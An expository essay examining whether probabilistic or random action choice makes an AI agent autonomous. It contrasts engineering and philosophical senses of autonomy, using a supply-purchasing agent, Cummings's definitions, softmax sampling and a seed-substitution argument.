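# Does probabilistic decision-making make an AI system autonomous?

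## The question and the terms it needs

The word "autonomy" joins the Greek words *autos* (self) and *nomos* (law), and in moral and political philosophy an autonomous person is one who lives by a law of their own. Engineers use "autonomous" for cars, drones and software that run without a person at the controls. The two uses are usually compatible, but they conflict when some engineers claim that a machine becomes autonomous, rather than merely automated, once it reasons with probabilities and may do different things on the same input. Critics answer that a machine that chooses at random within limits people have set does not govern itself.

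A small company might use a purchasing agent to order its office supplies. The agent is a program built on a large language model (an AI system that produces text piece by piece from probabilities). It may spend up to 500 dollars, and only at two approved suppliers, A and B. When paper runs low, it reads the suppliers' prices, delivery times and past mistakes and computes a probability of choosing each one, say 70 per cent for A and 30 per cent for B. It then uses a random number to pick the supplier according to those probabilities, so it may buy from A one time and from B the next, even if the figures are the same. Nobody at the company looks at the order before it goes out.

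Whether the agent is autonomous depends on what the word means. If it means that the agent does its job unsupervised, then it plainly is. If it means that the agent sets its own ends and limits, it is hard to see how it could be, since the company set them. Neither answer requires knowing anything about the random draw, and the dispute is over whether the draw should affect the answer.

### Four notions behind one word

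An *automated system* carries out a process without human intervention under specified conditions. A system has *operational independence* to the extent that it acts for some time without a person directing or approving each step. *Agency* is the capacity to pursue goals, whoever set them. *Self-governance* is a more demanding notion, and it is what philosophers usually mean by autonomy. A self-governing being directs its conduct by goals or standards that are its own. The opposite of self-governance is heteronomy, which means being governed by something else.

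| | Automated | Operationally independent | Agency | Self-governing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | yes | yes, for months | next to none | no |
| Lift | yes | little | next to none | no |
| Purchasing agent | yes | yes | yes | in dispute |
| Adult person | no | usually | yes | usually |

The lift is included as an example because automation and operational independence are easy to confuse. Its controller manages the doors, the speed and the stop level with the floor, but it makes a trip only when somebody presses a button. In some buildings with observant Jewish residents, a lift is switched on the Sabbath to a mode in which it stops at each floor in turn, all day, so that no one has to press anything. The lift has far more operational independence in this mode but is otherwise the same machine.

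Whether a thermostat has any agency is partly a matter of taste, since one could call keeping a room at 20 degrees a goal. Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, treat agency as a profile of several capacities that come in degrees, including representing the surroundings, planning and learning. They place a motion-sensitive light switch at the very bottom because it has only a fixed response to a stimulus, but think a robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room has some claim to being an agent. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, is stricter and puts the thermostat below the minimum for an agent because its threshold is fixed, it appraises nothing, and its behaviour is merely triggered. The dispute about autonomy depends little on where this line falls, because the purchasing agent, which weighs options against an aim, counts as an agent on any reasonable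 reading of "agency".

An AI system can lose operational independence and still have agency. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, describe a low-autonomy agent as one that pauses for approval at frequent checkpoints. If the company required a person to approve every order, its purchasing agent would still compare suppliers for the same purpose, but with much less independence. Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat agency and autonomy as separately adjustable.

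Self-governance is also possible without operational independence. A patient recovering from a knee operation may decide to do exactly what her physiotherapist tells her, movement by movement. She is closely directed during the session, but she has adopted the standard she follows and can drop it. A thermostat, by contrast, runs unattended all winter but does not govern itself. Self-governance without agency does seem impossible, since a being that pursues nothing has no conduct to govern.

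On these definitions, "automated" and "autonomous" are not opposites, though engineers often treat them that way. IEEE's overview *Autonomous Systems* describes an automatic system as one that executes a fixed sequence of operations, and an autonomous system as one that monitors its surroundings and adjusts its behaviour to stay on course for its goal. This distinction is based on flexibility, so a program with no randomness could count as autonomous, and so could one whose owner set all its goals. The overview describes the objectives as "assigned".

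### Policy, draw and scope

A *policy*, in the technical sense, is the rule that maps an agent's situation to an action. "Buy from whichever supplier is cheaper today" is a policy, and anyone who knows the rule and today's prices can predict the purchase. The purchasing agent has a *stochastic policy*, which assigns probabilities to the possible actions. A further step then picks one action at random according to those probabilities, like drawing a ball blindfolded from a bag of seven red balls and three blue ones. What the agent has worked out about the suppliers determines the probabilities but has no further influence on which action is picked.

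An ordinary computer makes random choices using a pseudorandom generator, an arithmetic procedure whose output looks patternless. The generator's starting number, the *random seed*, determines all of its output. If the seed and inputs are the same and the rest of the computation repeats exactly, the agent will buy from the same supplier every time.

Assigning probabilities and choosing at random according to them are separate steps. The company could keep the first and drop the second by having the agent always buy from the supplier with the higher probability. The agent would still reason with probabilities, but it would always make the same choice given the same figures. People call both arrangements "probabilistic decision-making", and an argument that works for one may fail for the other.

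The *scope* is the set of limits that people put on an agent's task, tools, spending and permitted actions. For the purchasing agent, it is office supplies, an ordering tool, a 500-dollar budget and two names on a list. Reid and colleagues call a large part of this the "action space", meaning the tools, permissions and systems available to the agent. Such limits are a normal part of the design. The Australian government's *Agentic AI addendum* defines agentic AI in terms of systems that act independently to achieve "predefined objectives within defined permissions and constraints".

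The purchasing agent draws only from suppliers within its scope, so chance can never lead it to supplier C. The width of the scope and the amount of randomness can also vary independently. The company might approve fifty suppliers and forbid any random draw, or approve two and have the agent toss a fair coin. With fifty suppliers and no draw, the agent would have a much wider scope, but anyone who knew its rule and its data could predict every choice.

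### The two criteria

According to the *probabilistic criterion*, a system is autonomous if it chooses its actions by probabilistic reasoning, so that the same input can lead to different actions. Mary Cummings, an engineer who works on drones and driverless cars, uses this criterion to distinguish autonomous systems from automated ones.

According to the *governance criterion*, a system is autonomous only if it holds the authority over its own goals and limits. Whoever holds that authority, whether the agent or someone else, is the *locus of governance*. The vocabularies of two technical standards bodies, ISO and SAE International, lean towards this criterion. The purchasing agent is governed by the company, which is its *principal*, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts.

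Probabilistic choice is supposed to be sufficient for autonomy, and inner governance is supposed to be necessary for it. Applying these two criteria to the purchasing agent leads to opposite conclusions.

Probabilistic choice is a poor criterion for operational independence. The Sabbath lift runs all day without using random numbers, while a purchasing agent that uses one for every order still has to wait for a person to click before placing it. Those who reject the probabilistic criterion may well mean self-governance by "autonomy", but it would take more argument to show that those who accept it mean operational independence. Anyone who holds that probabilistic choice makes a system autonomous therefore needs a reason other than working without supervision for tying autonomy to chance.

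The governance criterion is also unclear about exactly what must lie inside the system. Ferreira offers a comparatively lenient version. He asks whether anyone holds a mandate over an agent, meaning a revocable authorisation that fixes what it may do on their behalf. An agent under a mandate is "delegated". Any other agent is autonomous, even if its goals originally came from outside and an owner can still shut it down. His examples include a game-playing program that trains against itself, which he classes as autonomous, and a coding agent working for a developer, which he classes as delegated. The purchasing agent is clearly delegated. A critic who holds that self-governance requires goals of one's own would deny that even the game-playing program is autonomous, because its designers chose the game and what counts as winning.

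Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, also use the word "locus", but in a different sense. They write that autonomous agents must remain "the primary locus of decision-making", though a user may give them a high-level goal. They exclude the trading algorithms on financial exchanges, which rigidly execute strategies that people programmed. The purchasing agent would probably qualify, since no one at the company decides which supplier gets a given order. But an agent can choose the supplier without having any authority over the budget or the list of suppliers. Lee and colleagues also suggest that experimenters treat autonomy as an adjustable parameter, such as the size of the permitted action space or the frequency of audits. That makes good sense for operational independence, but it would be an odd measure of self-governance, because someone else sets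 the parameter.

The choice between a strict and a lenient reading of autonomy affects how we classify AI agents in general. Chai and Railton observe that, for now, operators specify most of an AI system's goals, and the system is free only to form sub-goals and carry out plans. If autonomy requires authority over one's own ends, hardly any AI agent in use today has it.

### How current work on AI agents uses the word

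Going by how AI agents are usually defined, the purchasing agent would count as autonomous. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) compared seven influential definitions of AI agents, published between 1995 and 2024, and found that all of them treat autonomy as a key property. They acknowledge that philosophers understand the term in several ways, but define it as the capacity to act "without external direction or control". Their six-level scale of autonomy runs from a system that can act only as its principal dictates to one that performs every task without oversight.

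The seven definitions vary more than that summary suggests. Franklin and Graesser (1997) wrote that an autonomous agent acts "in pursuit of its own agenda", while Wooldridge (1999) wrote that agents act autonomously to meet "their design objectives", which someone else sets. Shavit and colleagues (2023) came closest to the probabilistic criterion by requiring that no one has specified the system's behaviour in advance, but a chess program with no randomness also finds moves that nobody specified. None of the seven definitions mentions chance in the agent's own choices. Only Wooldridge's refers to non-determinism, and it does so to describe how the environment appears to respond.

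The OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026) maps definitions from 18 sources, a larger comparison with a similar result. Most definitions of an AI agent included autonomy, understood as acting without direct human involvement, according to *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is* in the trade publication PPC Land. The OECD graded autonomy from systems that only recommend to systems that act entirely on their own. It reserves "agency" for systems that formulate goals independently, reason over the long term and adapt their strategy. This requires much more than pursuing goals, whoever set them, and overlaps with what this report calls self-governance, so the OECD's terms don't match the ones used here.

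Some papers depart from the prevailing use. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), which reports experiments on whom people see as the cause of an AI system's actions, distinguishes self-sufficiency from self-directedness and includes generating one's own goals in self-directedness. Others start with one sense and end with the other. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) opens its discussion with "Autonomy is to self-govern" and infers from this the absence of direct, real-time human intervention. Neither implies the other, because the thermostat runs without intervention but does not govern itself, while the patient governs herself under her physiotherapist's supervision. In *Mind the Gap*, Jego (2026) examined eleven regulatory instruments and industry frameworks and complains that legal definitions treat autonomy as a scalar, a single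 quantity of which a system has more or less. A single scale of supervision would not show a change in who sets the goals.

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) is the most useful survey for the probabilistic criterion because it treats variable behaviour and autonomy separately. Lassiter and Bent define autonomy as the ability to operate independently of human intervention or guidance. They classify variation between runs of the same task under consistency, and their formulas give an agent a higher score the more alike its runs are. In one of their examples, an agent that handles returned goods for a shop sometimes confirms receipt, restocks the item and refunds the customer, and sometimes only pays the refund. They do not treat this variation as a sign of independence. By the same measures, a purchasing agent that buys from A on one run and from B on the next, with identical figures,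 would tend to score lower on consistency and no higher on autonomy.

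## Defining autonomy as probabilistic reasoning

Mary Cummings defines autonomy as probabilistic reasoning in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare* (2017), a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House. By her definition, an automated system reasons deterministically by clear if-then-else rules, so the same input always gives the same output unless something fails. An autonomous system reasons probabilistically. It guesses at the best course of action from its sensor data, and given the same input it "will not necessarily produce the exact same behaviour every time".

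Cummings supports this definition by comparing drones with driverless cars. A drone can find its way with maps of routes, obstacles and no-fly zones, and there is little in the sky for it to hit. A driverless car has to track every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian nearby, compute where their paths might cross its own, and estimate what each of them will do in the next few seconds. This takes so much computation that, to act in time, the car has to settle for best guesses based on probability distributions. She thinks a task begins to call for autonomy when its rules are incomplete and the uncertainty grows.

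Cummings applied the definition strictly. Some military drones could take off, photograph a target and return home, but she classed them as automated because they did not "reason on the fly". For her, autonomy is a way of reasoning when the facts are uncertain. This differs from operational independence, which such drones largely have. It also differs from self-governance, because someone else can set the system's goal. In a 2019 article for Technology and Society, she described autonomous weapons as ones that receive a goal, such as finding and killing the enemy, and carry out the mission by themselves.

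### Later versions

Cummings has restated the distinction several times and has dropped varying output from it. In the Technology and Society article, automated systems apply repeatable rules to unambiguous data, while autonomous systems generate alternatives and make decisions under uncertainty. She noted that people often call these capabilities "self-governing" and that many systems fall between the two types.

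She also told congressional staff in 2019 that autonomy involves probabilistic reasoning, but that Waymo and Tesla were still stuck at the automation stage, according to Duke Today's *The 'Car Wrecks' Ahead in the World of Artificial Intelligence and Transportation* (2019). The second claim is hard to reconcile with her Chatham House paper, which uses driverless cars as its main example of machines that guess from probabilities.

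In an interview with the Carnegie Council (2021), she said there was "no crisp boundary". In her example, an automated thermostat turns on the heat when the temperature falls below a set point. An autonomous one would also consider the time of day, the owner's routine and whether the owner is wearing a sweater, and then guess whether the owner wants heat. She advised drawing the line where uncertainty has serious consequences. Taken literally, that advice would exclude the autonomous thermostat in her example, since the owner can correct a wrong guess by turning a dial.

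The largest change came in 2025 with Cummings's *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*. She used the same-input test to distinguish symbolic AI, which runs on encoded rules, from neural networks. She called systems that act without human guidance to achieve a goal "agentic AI" and charted them by their degree of non-determinism and their danger to people. Robot vacuum cleaners on the chart range from those that follow a repeatable path to those that turn in random directions, and all of them count as agentic. The chart therefore separates acting without guidance from acting at random, which the 2017 definition did not.

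Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI*, kept the chart and also wrote that no company operates an actual self-driving car, because people assist all of them remotely. In the 2025 paper, she had traced this dependence to the cars' reasoning, which cannot cope with uncertainty. On that view, a car that reasons from probabilities is self-driving only if it reasons well enough to manage without people.

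Other writers have used the original contrast and looser ones. Open Road Law Blog's *Our Expectations for Advanced Vehicle Technologies Are Outpacing the Technology* (2019) repeats the claim that probabilistic models yield different outcomes from the same starting point, and presents such models as necessary for autonomous vehicles. Murphy (2019), in *Introduction to AI Robotics*, associates autonomy with an "open world", where a robot's models are only partly correct and it must sense its surroundings and adapt. *Automation vs Autonomy*, a reading outline for a robotics course, lists the contrast between deterministic and non-deterministic actions as one of four "sliders", along with planning, open or closed worlds, and how the system represents knowledge.

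### Three properties that come apart

The 2017 definition combines three properties: estimating probabilities, choosing actions at random, and being unpredictable to observers. A system can have any one of them without the other two.

Suppose a navigation system has to choose between a motorway and a back road. The motorway takes 30 minutes when it is clear and 70 when it is jammed, and the back road always takes 40. If the system puts the chance of a jam at 20 per cent, the expected time on the motorway is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 70 = 38 minutes, so it recommends the motorway. At 30 per cent, the expected time rises to 42 minutes, so it recommends the back road. The system reasons about uncertainty, but it always gives the same recommendation for the same data, and anyone with the data could work out that recommendation by hand.

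*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes ACAS X, which advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its predecessor, TCAS, used a large set of rules and a deterministic model of how pilots respond. The rules did not handle a case in 2002 in which one pilot followed TCAS and another followed a conflicting instruction from air traffic control, and the two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany.

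The designers of ACAS X replaced the rules with probabilities. Once a second, the system estimates a probability distribution over the positions and velocities of the aircraft, then looks up the best advisory in a table. To build the table, the designers assigned a very large penalty to a near-collision and a small one to an unnecessary alert, then computed the expected penalty of each action in as many as 10 million possible states. The system always chooses the action with the lowest expected penalty. In the simplified example that Kochenderfer and colleagues give, it even breaks ties between climbing and descending the same way every time. ACAS X is thus autonomous by the first half of Cummings's definition and automated by the second half.

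Conversely, a thermostat could act at random without estimating anything, by flipping a coin every ten minutes to decide whether to heat the room. Unlike an ordinary thermostat, it would produce a range of behaviours on the same input, but it could not reliably keep the room warm. Cummings need not call it autonomous, since she also requires probabilistic reasoning. But the example suggests that the reasoning alone makes a system autonomous under her definition, and that the requirement of varied behaviour adds nothing.

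Unpredictability depends on the observer. If the thermostat's coin is really a pseudorandom generator, an engineer who knows the seed can predict the heating schedule for the whole winter. A chess program that makes no random choices can still surprise every opponent.

A language model's answers can vary even when nothing is chosen at random. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and his colleagues at Thinking Machines gave a large model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times. The model was set to always take the likeliest next piece of text, but it produced 80 different answers. All the answers were identical for the first 102 pieces, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

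The answers varied because of how the server did its arithmetic. A server processes many users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which it adds up rounded numbers. A different order can give a slightly different sum, which is enough to change the model's choice when two words are almost equally probable. When Thinking Machines changed the software so that the number of requests no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers were the same. This result is a counterexample to Cummings's 2025 claim that neural networks give different outputs every time they run, even on the same input. The model computed probabilities both before and after the change, and drew nothing at random in either case. If varying behaviour were part of what makes a system autonomous, the change to the arithmetic would have made the model less autonomous.

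The three properties often occur together for practical reasons. A car's sensors almost never give exactly the same readings twice, so a fully deterministic car can seem to behave differently in the same situation. Some planning programs also save time by testing a random sample of possible routes. But these are facts about particular machines and do not show that guessing under uncertainty requires variation.

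### Covrigaru and Lindsay's argument

Covrigaru and Lindsay rejected this kind of criterion in *Deterministic Autonomous Systems* (1991), long before Cummings proposed hers. They start from the common intuition that a dog is autonomous and a chess computer is not, even though the computer is far better at a difficult intellectual task. They accept this intuition but reject the explanation a layperson might give, that the dog is autonomous because it is unpredictable.

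On what they call the standard scientific view, a dog, like the computer, is a physical system whose behaviour is deterministic in principle. They acknowledge that the laws of quantum physics are not deterministic, but point out that scientists generally assume this is irrelevant to how animals and computers behave. If both the dog and the computer are deterministic, indeterminacy cannot distinguish them. Unpredictability cannot distinguish them either, because research on chaos has shown that even simple deterministic mechanisms can be unpredictable. They conclude that indeterminacy and unpredictability "will not suffice as criteria of autonomy".

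Cummings could reply that her definition concerns only a system's inputs and outputs. A dog that eats one biscuit and ignores the next has behaved differently on the same input, whether or not the laws of nature determined it to do so.

The dog's internal state has changed, however, because it is now less hungry, and machines have internal states too. A lift called to the third floor goes up or down depending on where it is. If "input" means only what arrives from outside, then even the lift varies its behaviour on the same input. If "input" includes everything stored inside the machine, then it includes the random seed, and the purchasing agent from the first section will always buy from the same supplier on the same input. One could exclude only the seed from the input, but Cummings gives no reason to do this.

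### Choosing among goals

According to Covrigaru and Lindsay, the chess computer lacks the right kind of goals. Its one top-level goal is to win, and any subgoals it may form, such as capturing a bishop, serve that end. An autonomous system has several top-level goals that it could pursue independently of each other, and it selects which one to pursue next.

Some of these goals should also be homeostatic, meaning that the system has to keep meeting them. A maid who has to make sure there are always clean dishes in the cabinet, for example, is never finished, unlike a child who only has to wash the dishes in the sink.

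On this view, it does not matter where the goals come from. Someone who chooses between watching television and going to the cinema decides autonomously even if both goals existed beforehand. Covrigaru and Lindsay also consider a program that generates its own goals at random, and deny that this would make it autonomous. Their example is useful against the probabilistic criterion because one might expect chance to matter more in choosing goals than in choosing actions.

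The operating system UNIX, one of the account's own examples, poses a difficulty for it. UNIX divides a computer's time among running programs, and it acquires a new goal whenever a user starts a program. The example is meant to show that acquiring new goals is not enough for autonomy. But UNIX also holds many unrelated goals at once and selects which to serve next, which is close to what autonomy requires on this account. One possible reply is that UNIX shows too few of the other listed signs of autonomy, such as robustness and adaptive movement. The more natural reply is that the goals belong to the users, but this is hard to reconcile with the account's claim that it makes no difference whether goals arise inside or outside the system.

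It is also unclear how to count goals. The purchasing agent keeps the stockroom full and spending down, which looks like two goals. The company could rewrite them as one goal, minimising the combined cost of purchases and shortages, and the agent would place the same orders. A robot vacuum cleaner might have two independent goals, cleaning the floor and staying charged, or it might charge itself only so that it can clean.

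Covrigaru and Lindsay acknowledge that autonomy is "in the eye of the beholder" and treat it as a property of a description of a system. Two people who disagree about whether the purchasing agent is autonomous could therefore both be right, so the criterion cannot settle their dispute.

Even if we agree on how to count goals, their number seems to be the wrong measure of autonomy. Suppose the company also gives the agent the job of booking staff travel and lets it decide which job to do first. The agent now chooses between two independent top-level goals, but the company still sets both jobs and both budgets. A mathematician who gives up everything else to work on one problem has fewer goals than before, although she may have chosen her life more deliberately than most people do. Covrigaru and Lindsay could reply that she still has to eat and sleep, but those needs seem unlikely to be what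 makes her autonomous.

The computer scientists Luck and d'Inverno define autonomy by where an agent's goals come from. In their hierarchy, agents are objects with goals, and autonomous agents are agents with motivations. An ordinary agent adopts its goals from another agent, which may have adopted them from a third. In *Autonomy*, they end this regress by defining autonomous agents as those that generate their own goals from motivations. UNIX would fail this test, as would the purchasing agent if it has only the company's goals. But Luck and d'Inverno also note that people can design an agent's motivations, so someone else may still have determined which goals it generates.

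### Testing systems whose behaviour varies

Cummings's definition does identify a real engineering problem. One test is enough to show what a system does on a given input if it always responds to that input in the same way, but it shows very little if the system chooses at random. Suppose that a driverless car has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making a dangerous choice on each independent run of a certain situation. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* runs is 0.999 to the power *n*, so a tester needs about 3,000 runs of that situation alone to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure.

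Probabilistic systems can also be hard to test even when their behaviour is not random. In Technology and Society, Cummings wrote that engineers did not know how to test these systems for errors. Her example was a vision program that failed to recognise a school bus, a motor scooter and a fire engine in unusual positions. Such a program could make the same mistake every time and still pass its tests if none of them included a bus lying on its side.

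Cummings's data on self-driving car crashes in California in 2023 suggest that unfamiliar situations are the larger part of the problem. Half of the crashes probably involved the car braking for an obstacle that did not exist, 33 per cent followed unexpected actions by other people, 10 per cent involved missed obstacles, and 7 per cent involved bad plans. Developers had anticipated only the last two categories, and learned of the others once the cars were on real roads. This is why she wants AI weapons tested on physical ranges rather than in simulation alone. But none of these categories depends on random choice, and a deterministic car could repeatedly brake for the same nonexistent obstacle.

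ACAS X shows that a system that reasons with probabilities can still be inspected. Its designers put all the complexity of its decisions into a table, which Kochenderfer and colleagues point out that regulators can standardise and certify. If a system does choose at random, engineers can record the seed and replay a bad run, but the recording will not show which scenes they have failed to test.

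## How a stochastic policy works, and what changes when the randomness is removed

A random system consists of a fixed rule, called a stochastic policy, and a supply of random numbers, so an engineer can replay a bad run. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a standard textbook on machines that learn from rewards, Sutton and Barto (2018) write the policy as π(a|s), the probability that an agent takes action *a* in situation *s*. In each situation, the probabilities of all the actions add up to 1. A deterministic policy is the special case in which one action has probability 1 and the rest have probability 0.

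A common way to arrive at the probabilities is the softmax rule. The agent gives each action a score *z*, which can be any number, and then computes

π(a|s) = exp(z(a)/T) / Σ exp(z(b)/T)

Here exp(x) is the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power x, the sum runs over every available action *b*, and *T* is a positive number called the temperature. The exponential turns every score into a positive number, and dividing by the sum makes the results add up to 1.

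Suppose the purchasing agent gives supplier A a score of 2, supplier B a score of 1 and supplier C a score of 0, and the temperature is 1. The exponentials of the scores are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107, so the probabilities are about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The agent would buy from C about once in eleven orders, but the company has not approved C, so the program leaves it out of the sum and divides by 10.107 instead. This gives probabilities of about 0.731 for A and 0.269 for B. A is still about 2.7 times as likely as B, and C has a probability of zero whatever its score.

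The scope determines which actions the agent can draw, and the policy determines how often it draws each one. Formal models also separate the two. For example, *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) first defines the set of actions available in each state, then a strategy that chooses among them, with or without randomness.

The temperature controls how evenly the probabilities are spread. The agent buys from A 88 per cent of the time at a temperature of 0.5, and 62 per cent of the time at a temperature of 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the agent almost always buys from A. At exactly zero the formula would divide by zero, so programmers treat that setting as an instruction to take the highest score. If someone at the company raised the temperature from 0 to 2, an agent that had always bought from A would give B more than a third of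 its orders, but its authority over the budget and the list of suppliers would stay the same.

Language models use the softmax rule to choose each piece of text. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes a simplified customer-service agent that looks up the order with probability 0.64, passes the case to a person with probability 0.20, asks for clarification with 0.14 and refuses the request with 0.02. A real model chooses among tens of thousands of pieces of text, and each choice affects the next. One different piece can turn a command to look up an order into a command to pass the case to a person, so randomness in choosing text can change which action the agent takes.

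In practice, a more random policy can lead to less operational independence. Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, estimated a policy from a multinational company's purchasing records of 251,734 cases and 42 kinds of action. Their estimate of π(a|s) is the share of times that action *a* came next in situation *s*. For example, after the company recorded an invoice, it cleared the invoice next in 66 per cent of instances.

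Pal and Bhattacharya then simulated an agent that always takes the most frequent next step, but hands the decision to a person when the records contain too few similar situations, too much money is at stake, or the probabilities are too evenly spread. They measure the spread by entropy, −Σ π log₂ π, which is 0 when one action is certain and 1 when two actions are equally likely. For probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269, the entropy is 0.84.

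### Moving the chance into a seed

To choose according to its probabilities, the purchasing agent can draw a random number *u*, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and buy from A if *u* is below 0.731 and from B otherwise. Over many orders, about 73 per cent will go to A.

The agent's choice is then a deterministic function of the situation and *u*. With these scores, *u* = 0.4 always leads to A and *u* = 0.9 always leads to B. Hydari and Iqbal describe a language model's output as a sample from a distribution when the state of the random number generator is not fixed, and as a deterministic function of the model's inputs when that state is also fixed. For a single order, *u* can serve as the seed.

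The agent could also make its random choice once, at the start. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) uses this idea in a proof, replacing a random choice at some point in a policy with a random choice among several policies, each with a fixed action at that point. The company could likewise draw a thousand random numbers in January and store them in a file. Each order for the rest of the year would then follow from the file and the suppliers' figures.

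Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, described a computer whose instructions include throwing a die. He noted that people sometimes say such a machine has free will, "though I would not use this phrase myself". He added that an observer cannot normally tell whether a machine has a random element, because basing its choices on the digits of pi can produce a similar effect.

### The seed-substitution argument

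Turing's observation suggests an argument against the probabilistic criterion. Suppose the purchasing agent takes its numbers from a physical random source, such as radioactive decay, and the company replaces this source with a stored seed.

1. Any agent that uses a physical random source could have a twin that uses a stored seed instead.
2. The twin has the same goals, reasoning and scope as the original.
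3. Agents with the same goals, reasoning and scope are equally autonomous.
4. Therefore the twin is as autonomous as the original, although it does nothing by chance.

If this is right, randomness alone cannot make the original agent autonomous. The argument does not show whether both agents are autonomous or neither is.

Engineers have already built agents that repeat themselves exactly, which weakens the objection that some agents could not have such a twin. *The Three-Ring Architecture* (2026), a proposal for governing agents inside organisations, offers support for that objection when it compares a language model to dice and claims that its deviations have "no deterministic origin". However, *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) cites a system that achieved bit-for-bit identical output on fixed hardware. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), which presents a method for tracing agents' failures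 to their causes, reports that a model running locally on one request at a time gives an exact replay with a fixed seed. Models hosted by a provider do not, seemingly because users do not control the servers, and some of them may not even accept a temperature setting.

Nobody can know in advance what a physical source of randomness will produce, so nobody can prepare a twin that will make the same purchases. This is a better version of the objection, but the twin only needs to have the same probabilities. If it must also make the same purchases, an engineer can record the numbers from the physical source and run the twin on them afterwards.

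Another objection to the claim that the swap changes nothing else is that whoever chooses the seed can choose the purchases. An employee with a friend at supplier B could try different seeds until one of them sent the next big order to B. The program's stated goals and list of suppliers would be the same, but the employee would have made the decision. The argument therefore has to assume that whoever sets the seed does so without looking at the results. This is fair, since the original agent also needs a source that nobody has rigged, and the employee could have got the same result by tampering with the physical source. In both cases the problem is that someone else has taken over the choice, which supports the governance criterion.

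Not everyone will accept that goals, reasoning and scope settle how autonomous an agent is. Libertarians about free will hold that free will requires some choices not to be determined by earlier events. They could say that free choice might be possible for a system that uses physical chance, but not for one whose randomness comes from a stored seed.

A defender of the probabilistic criterion can more simply accept that the twin is autonomous, because it still reasons with probabilities and still buys from A one day and from B the next given the same figures. On this view, variation matters regardless of its physical source.

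One answer to this reply is to imagine that the company goes further and sets *u* to 0.5 for every order. The agent still computes 0.731 and 0.269 from the same figures and for the same purpose, but now it always buys from A. If it was autonomous before and is not now, its autonomy depended on a number that has nothing to do with paper or suppliers, which is hard to believe.

Fixing *u* is a bigger change than swapping the source, because B then gets no orders, while the swap leaves the probability of each purchase unchanged. If the agent had a good reason to spread its orders, it now does its job less well. How strong this second step is therefore depends on when an agent has a reason to act at random.

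### When acting at random helps

In many standard problems, an agent has no such reason. A finite Markov decision process is a model with a limited number of states and actions, in which the current state and the chosen action determine the probabilities of what happens next. *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* gives the example of an agent crossing a grid of squares. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.7 and slips to each side with probability 0.15.

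Even in random surroundings, some deterministic policy is at least as good as every random one if the agent can see which state it is in and wants the highest expected total reward, with later rewards counting for somewhat less. The expected result of a random choice is a weighted average of the expected results of the individual actions, and an average cannot be higher than the highest value in it. Suppose buying from A is worth 2 and buying from B is worth 1. Choosing A with probability 0.731 and B with probability 0.269 is worth 0.731 × 2 + 0.269 × 1 = 1.731 on average, while always buying from A is worth 2. When two actions are equally good, choosing randomly between them neither helps nor hurts.

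This theorem does not cover an opponent who adapts to the agent. In the game of matching pennies, two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails. One player wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. A player who follows a predictable pattern will lose every round once her opponent works it out. If she plays heads with probability *p*, an opponent who knows *p* can win with probability *p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is larger. Her best choice is *p* = 1/2, which limits the opponent to winning half the time.

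A stored seed protects her as well as radioactive decay does, provided that the opponent cannot find it out.

Random choice also helps an agent explore. Suppose B delivered late once and now has a low score. An agent that always buys from the supplier with the highest score will never find out that B has hired more drivers. An occasional random order from B would give the agent up-to-date information. A rule to try B on every tenth order would do the same without any randomness.

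An agent may also benefit from randomness if it cannot tell two places apart. In an example from Sutton and Barto, a corridor has three squares with the goal beyond the right-hand end. "Left" and "right" work normally in the first and third squares, but in the middle square they are swapped. The agent starts in the first square, all the squares look the same to it, and it has no memory. If it always chooses right, it goes back and forth between the first two squares forever. If it always chooses left, it never leaves the first.

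An agent that tosses a fair coin at every step reaches the goal in 12 steps on average. Without memory, its best policy is to go right about 59 per cent of the time, which lowers the average to about 11.7. The randomness is a poor substitute for memory, because an agent that can count its steps reaches the goal in three by going right, left, right.

The corridor also shows that an agent and its twin can differ in memory. A twin that reads numbers from a stored list has to remember its place in the list, and the original may have no such memory. With the right seed, the twin would go right, left, right every time it started. To make the comparison fair, we should give both agents a counter that they can use only to fetch the next random number.

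### When a limit makes randomness optimal

People can also give an agent a reason to act at random by limiting what it may do. Suppose an express order is worth 10 to the company and costs 4 to deliver, while a standard order is worth 4 and costs nothing to deliver. The company requires delivery costs to average no more than 2 per order. If the agent chooses express with probability *q*, the average cost is 4*q*, so *q* can be at most 1/2. The average value is 10*q* + 4(1 − *q*) = 4 + 6*q*, which rises with *q*, so the best choice is *q* = 1/2. This gives an average value of 7 per order, compared with 4 if the agent always chose standard. Always choosing express would break the limit.

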